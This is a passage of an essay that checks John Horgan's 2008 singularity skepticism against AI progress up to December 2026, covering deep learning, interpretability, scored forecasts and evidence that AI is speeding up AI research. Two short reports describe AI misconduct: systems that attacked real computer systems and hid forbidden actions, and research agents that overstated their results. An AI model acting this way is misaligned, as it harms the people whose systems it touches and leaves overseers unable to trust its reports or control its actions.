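In November 2011, Japan's K computer passed ten quadrillion operations a second, the essay's estimate for the brain, but nothing like human intelligence followed. The breakthrough in image recognition came less than a year later on much weaker hardware. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a deep network on 1.2 million photographs in about a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. Together the cards could perform about 3 trillion operations a second, roughly one three-thousandth of the K computer's speed. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the network had an error rate of 15.3%, compared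 with 26.2% for the runner-up.

This supports Horgan's point, which Kurzweil also accepted, that speed alone is not enough. But both men treated hardware and software as separate problems. In deep learning, computing power helps produce the software, because a faster machine can train a larger network on more data.

The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gives a sense of the amounts involved. It has 175 billion weights, and its training text contained about 300 billion word fragments. Each weight takes part in about six operations per fragment, two when the network runs forwards and four when backpropagation runs backwards:

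6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

At ten quadrillion operations a second, that would take one year. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of November 2026, could in theory do it in about 40 hours. Real training runs are less efficient, but the calculation shows why the method had to wait for hardware. The singularitarians were right that faster computers would matter a great deal, although the 10¹⁶ threshold had no special importance.

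### What the method had achieved by 2026

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had been trying to solve for decades. The problem concerns linear operators, which transform every vector in a space, as a rotation or a stretch does. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear operator has at least one line whose vectors stay on that line when transformed. Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator there also maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

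In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators with no such subspace in Banach spaces, a broader family in which vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles. The case of Hilbert space remained open, and in 2023 two preprints, one by Enflo, argued that every operator there does have one. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude proved the opposite by constructing an operator that has none. The paper is five pages long, Antipov reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research," 2026). In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the group Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the formal version of the proof and ran it through three proof-checking programs, which all accepted it.

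In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had also reported progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to prime numbers. Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

In 2008 Horgan called computers "idiot savants", a description that might still fit a machine that only proved theorems. But language models also write software, summarise documents and hold conversations. Although they may still lack some common sense, they are far more general than the computers Horgan had in mind, and their developers did not need to know how spikes carry meaning in a brain.

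### Did engineers copy the brain after all?

A defender of Horgan or Kurzweil could object that these neural networks draw on biology. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neurons on real ones in 1943. Convolution, the technique behind most image networks of the 2010s, also draws on neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at a particular angle in one part of the visual field. A convolutional network similarly applies small pattern detectors across the whole image. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards, owes much to research on how animals learn.

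AI drew on general ideas about brains and behaviour. Most of these ideas were decades old in 2008, and engineers could use them without knowing the neural code.

Engineers also simplified what they borrowed and added things with no known counterpart in the brain. Each neuron in a standard network outputs a single number instead of spikes, which is closest to the rate code that Horgan had dismissed as crude. This does not show that real brains use a rate code, only that a network can do a great deal without spike timing. Neuroscientists have not found the brain running backpropagation in the form engineers use. The Transformer, the architecture of most language models, came out of work on machine translation.

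A better version of the objection is that language models do take something from human minds, because they learn from text that people wrote. But nobody has to observe the brain processes that produced the text. In the terms of the 2025 brain emulation survey, training this way is closer to simulation than to emulation. It can produce a capable machine, but it would not preserve a particular person, which uploading is supposed to do.

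### Building without explaining

Developers did not need to understand intelligence before they could build it, since for the most part they can't explain their own systems. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* states that "nobody understands how large language models work" and compares the problem to neuroscientists' failure to crack the brain's code.

Researchers can easily make the kind of complete recording of a language model that Rose's imaginary "cerebroscope" would make of a brain. They can read every weight and every intermediate result, but Amodei describes what they find as billions of numbers whose workings are not obvious. Rose was right that a complete record does not by itself provide an explanation.

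The same example supports the main reply to Rose, that copying does not require interpretation. Anyone with a trained network's file can duplicate it, and the copy will work like the original even if nobody understands how the network works. Brains are harder to copy because nobody knows which physical details a copy would have to include.

Researchers studying artificial networks have also run into some of the puzzles in Horgan's essay. They found single neurons that respond to one person or concept, like the cell in a patient's brain that fired for Bill Clinton. Other neurons seemed to represent several unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across a group of neurons that overlaps with other groups. Anthropic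 used a method that looks for these groups and found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more.

Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the confusing neurons in one heavily studied image network resulted mostly from ordinary design flaws. After improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Even if this is correct, researchers built the models before they could explain them.

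Two leading laboratories have meanwhile scaled back their ambitions to explain how AI models work internally. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand these mechanisms fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Developers can evidently build capable systems without explaining how they work, but the lack of an explanation makes them harder to control.

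Building AI systems without the neural code also makes it harder to tell whether they are conscious. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Horgan described the mind as what lets people fall in love, notice the irony in a novel and admire a well-designed circuit. That list combines abilities with feelings. A language model can explain the irony in a novel or the merits of a circuit, and anyone can check whether the explanation is good, but a good explanation doesn't show whether the model feels anything while producing it. In the same issue, the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) predicted that people would eventually create conscious machines, though perhaps not in the ways that popular scenarios depicted.

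The AI achievements of 2026 do not settle whether models are conscious. Asking a model about its feelings is little help, because its training text is full of people describing theirs, and it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Examining the model's internal workings would help only if researchers knew what to look for, and the leading theories of consciousness differ on that.

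## How do the 2008 forecasts look now, and who has changed their mind?

*IEEE Spectrum*'s June 2008 issue included skeptics besides Horgan. The magazine asked scientists, engineers and executives whether the Singularity would happen, and their answers ranged from "by 2030" to never. By December 2026, AI had advanced faster than most of the skeptics expected and was helping to speed up its own development, but the runaway process described in the issue had not begun. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has changed his mind the most. Horgan has admitted that he did not foresee ChatGPT, but he has otherwise changed few of his views.

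Most of the claims below come from the original magazine pages of Koch and Tononi's *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), which also include Hofstadter's entry, and from Andy Ross's abridgement of the whole issue.

| Contributor | Claim in 2008 | Date or test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Horgan, journalist | No bionic merger or uploading any time soon | 2030, the date he attributed to Vinge | Not yet due, but likely to hold |
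| Vernor Vinge, novelist and computer scientist | Would be surprised if there were no Singularity by 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Strongly suspected there would be no human-like AI before 2030 | 2030, and four childhood abilities | Not yet due; machines have the language but not the dexterity |
| Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, neuroscientists | Conscious machines "eventually", perhaps not by copying the brain | Describing any picture as well as a person can | No date; machines are much closer to passing |
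| Steven Pinker, psychologist | "Never, ever" | None | Events could refute it but never confirm it |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Doubted it would happen in "the next couple of centuries" | About 2200 | Not yet due, but he has abandoned it |

### Which forecasts can anyone score?

Vinge's forecast was weaker than Horgan made it sound. Vinge, who died in 2024, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by the later date in the 2008 issue, provided that no catastrophe intervened, and *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) repeated both dates. Horgan turned this into a prediction that it would happen "no later than 2030". But people can be surprised by something they gave a one-in-ten chance, so if 2030 passes without a Singularity, that would be evidence against Vinge's forecast but wouldn't refute it.

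AI was one of Vinge's five routes to the Singularity. People might also become more intelligent by working closely with computers, or by improving their brains directly. Humanity and its networks might together form a superhuman being, or the microprocessors in everyday objects might form one. Horgan's objections about brain chips and uploading don't apply to all of these routes, and AI has advanced the most since 2008. Having so many routes also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. Vinge conceded that the network version would "leave room to argue about whether the singularity has happened or not".

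Brooks, then at MIT, offered a clearer test. He said that any artificial general intelligence would need a two-year-old's object recognition, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. A two-year-old can recognise a soccer cleat as a shoe without having seen one before. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, pick up a playing card and handle objects in a pocket without seeing them. An eight-year-old who sees her mother put a chocolate bar in a drawer and leave, and then sees her brother take it, knows that her mother still thinks it is there.

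Language models now converse far better than a four-year-old. They can usually solve the chocolate problem when someone writes it out, although that is easier than interpreting a real family's behaviour. Computer vision has also improved enormously, but robots still lack a six-year-old's dexterity. In the New York Times profile *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Fernholz describes Brooks's view that Silicon Valley's craze for humanoid robots is doomed to fail. In 2008, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore similarly did not see how machines would match human fingers and bodies, even if they became "intellectually more capable than humans".

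Brooks thought the four abilities might take 10 years or 100, which is too wide a range to be much use as a forecast. His 2030 date is more specific, but it refers to machines with both cognition and consciousness recognisably like ours. Since nobody can measure consciousness in a machine, he could defend that forecast however capable AI becomes.

Koch and Tononi proposed a test for consciousness. They would show a machine a picture, such as a film frame in which one man points a gun at another in front of shelves of bottles. The machine should recognise a robbery, probably in a liquor store, and understand that the second man has his hands up because of the gun. To count as having human-level consciousness, it would have to do this for any scene, so well that a human judge could not tell it from a person.

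In 2008 no program came close. Koch and Tononi thought a program would miss the robbery unless someone explicitly wrote a rule that a man, a gun and a terrified customer imply one. That resembles Horgan's mistake about cats and dogs. Models trained on images and text now interpret many such scenes without such a rule, though matching people on every possible scene is much harder. Koch and Tononi also mentioned a forerunner of the method that worked, Tomaso Poggio's layered networks of neuron-like elements at MIT, which learned to sort images. They considered these systems too brittle because they performed worse when the test moved from cloudy New England to sunny California.

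Passing the test would still not settle whether a machine was conscious. The test comes from integrated information theory, which Tononi developed, but according to that theory an ordinary computer could pass while being barely conscious. Koch seems to have changed his emphasis. According to a 2008 sidebar, he thought that computers built from ordinary, non-quantum circuits would probably be enough to reproduce brain functions, "including consciousness". In 2019 he published a book arguing that consciousness can't be computed. The two positions are compatible if he had specially designed circuits in mind, but that distinction is not in the sidebar.

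Pinker's "Never, ever" is hard to score for a different reason, since no date will prove him right. He argued that imagining a future is no evidence that it will happen, and gave domed cities and jet-pack commuting as examples. He did not deny that machines could reason, and Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, endorsed the idea that physical calculation can produce rationality. Capable AI therefore does not count against his forecast unless it also brings about the Singularity.

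Some of the boldness in the issue came from its editors. The economist Robin Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his printed article said "I expect" when predicting a social upheaval more dramatic than the industrial revolution. His last draft had used "may" instead.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In autumn 2026, three organisations published evidence about different parts of the feedback loop that Zorpette described, in which machines build better machines.

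The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's staff would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

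METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase in pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. But outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

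OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. OpenAI concluded that "humans are still central to AI development".

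Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, describe a harder test set by the research group Epoch AI. It tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen the human method. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best result achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. The agents also overstated their results.

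These findings are compatible because METR measured the progress of a company whose researchers use AI, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a project alone. AI can save researchers a great deal of time by writing code and watching experiments, even if it doesn't produce good ideas. Epoch AI's result is also narrow, since it involves a single invention and models that newer ones have already overtaken. Together, the three studies suggest that AI is accelerating AI research but that people still do essential parts of it.

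### Why twice as fast is not a Singularity

Zorpette's introduction, which Thinking as a Hobby quotes, describes new generations of machines arriving "in weeks or days". If a laboratory took six months to produce each generation of models, working twice as fast would cut that to three months. Cutting it to one week would require a 26-fold speed-up.

The work that people still do makes this difficult. Suppose AI takes over a share p of a project and does it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole project then speeds up by this factor:

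speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

If AI takes over half the work, the project runs twice as fast. For a 26-fold speed-up, AI would have to take over about 96%. This calculation is too simple, because AI might also suggest shortcuts or run experiments that people would never have had time for. But it shows how much the tasks that AI still fails at limit the speed-up. Experiments that need days of computing time would also slow the process, even if AI did all the thinking.

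The more worrying possibility is that the acceleration compounds. Suppose each advance that once took a year also doubles the speed of research. The first advance takes a year, the next six months, the one after that three months, and so on:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years

In theory, an unlimited number of advances would fit into two years. If research instead stayed at twice its old pace, a decade would bring 20 years' worth of progress, which would be dramatic but not runaway. We can't tell from one year of uncertain measurements which pattern AI research will follow.

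In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra takes seriously the possibility that the acceleration will compound, and calculates that a "naive extrapolation" would then lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not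 on what it had observed from current models.

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, gave the main counterargument in the 2008 issue. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, but ruled out runaway growth because exponential growth consumes exponentially growing resources. Chips, electricity and time for experiments could all become limits. But METR has found no clear bottleneck so far. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises this finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), but allows that bottlenecks could still appear or that the estimates could be wrong.

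A self-accelerating process has therefore probably begun in a limited sense, because AI is helping people build better AI sooner. The Singularity described in the 2008 issue would require much more, including explosive economic growth and machines that design their successors within weeks. Neither has happened, but the evidence no longer supports dismissing the feedback loop as fantasy.

### Hofstadter and Brooks move apart

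Hofstadter was less dismissive than Pinker in 2008, but he has since changed his mind about how soon AI could rival the human mind. On the magazine's form he wrote that the Singularity would happen "Someday in the distant future". He expected machines to become conscious and warned that humans "may well go the way of the dinosaurs". In 2023 he told an interviewer that systems like ChatGPT had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He had thought that anything close to a human mind was centuries away, and now feared that AI could soon leave humanity far behind.

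Brooks is still a skeptic. In 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, which he reviews every 1 January, so his skepticism is unusually easy to check. One is that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. In 2008 he saw no reason why humanoid robots with agile legs and dexterous hands should not exist by mid-century, so his criticism of today's humanoids is presumably about the current approach and timetable, not the goal.

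### What Horgan has said since

Horgan kept attacking the singularitarians, in Newsweek in 2009 and on a Scientific American blog in 2010. In the blog post, *Singularity Schtick*, he called the movement a "cult" and wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecasts or was using them to sell books and health supplements. Kurzweil had argued that the brain is simpler than it looks, because the genome that contains its design compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that geneticists and neuroscientists kept discovering deeper levels of complexity, and that the human genome had produced few of the promised medical benefits.

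Deep learning suggests that each of them had a point. A short training program can produce a very complicated network, much as Kurzweil supposed the genome produces the brain, but knowing the program is not enough to understand how the network works.

Horgan also kept comparing the Singularity with religion. In his introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he listed Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, among smart people who hold "preposterous" beliefs, along with a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. He published a revision of his 2008 essay in 2016, the year a deep-learning program, AlphaGo, beat one of the world's best Go players. In December 2020, months after OpenAI released GPT-3, he asked in a Scientific American column whether AI would ever live up to its hype. He pointed to AI results that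 other researchers could not replicate, and thought general intelligence remained as elusive as ever.

Horgan made his clearest concession on 26 February 2026, when he wrote in *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science*, "I admit I didn't see ChatGPT and other new AIs coming" (Horgan, 2026). He added that he had not foreseen how quickly the public would embrace them. The concession is limited, because he also said in the column that he resists making predictions about applied science, apart from an ironic passage about superintelligent machines in his 1996 book *The End of Science*. But the IEEE Spectrum essay was largely a prediction about applied science, covering brain implants, uploading and what computers would be able to do.

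He still doubted that AI would lead to "genuine scientific breakthroughs", such as cures for cancer and schizophrenia or solutions to the "cosmic mysteries". AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which makes his general doubt look weaker. But nobody has used AI to cure either disease or to explain why the universe exists.

Almost no advance in AI could refute Horgan's doubt about cosmic mysteries. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, Horgan (2026) imagined a godlike computer at the end of time trying to work out why there is something rather than nothing. He thought it would fail and "go bonkers", a conclusion he traced to a drug trip in 1981. "I cling to my conviction that reality is insoluble," he wrote, while allowing that he could be wrong. His claim that even a superintelligence could not answer the question he cares about most is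 very different from his 2008 argument that the Singularity was nowhere near.

Horgan's main complaint about AI in 2026 was that it harms human thinking. In the 26 February column he called it "catastrophic for the whole enterprise of serious intellectual inquiry" and wrote, "We're outsourcing our thinking to machines." He reported that almost all his students used AI almost all the time and feared it was becoming a crutch, and that they said so in papers they had written with its help. He also blamed AI for a flood of poor scientific papers. The students' comments are a reason for concern, but they do not show that the students' thinking has got worse. To find out, researchers would have to compare what students can do with and without AI over several years.

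In a 2026 podcast interview with Flux, Horgan said that AI was "going to make us dumber" and that he took quantum computing more seriously than large language models. He conceded that this might be irrational. He also said he was poorly equipped to argue about AI because he was trying to stay away from it.
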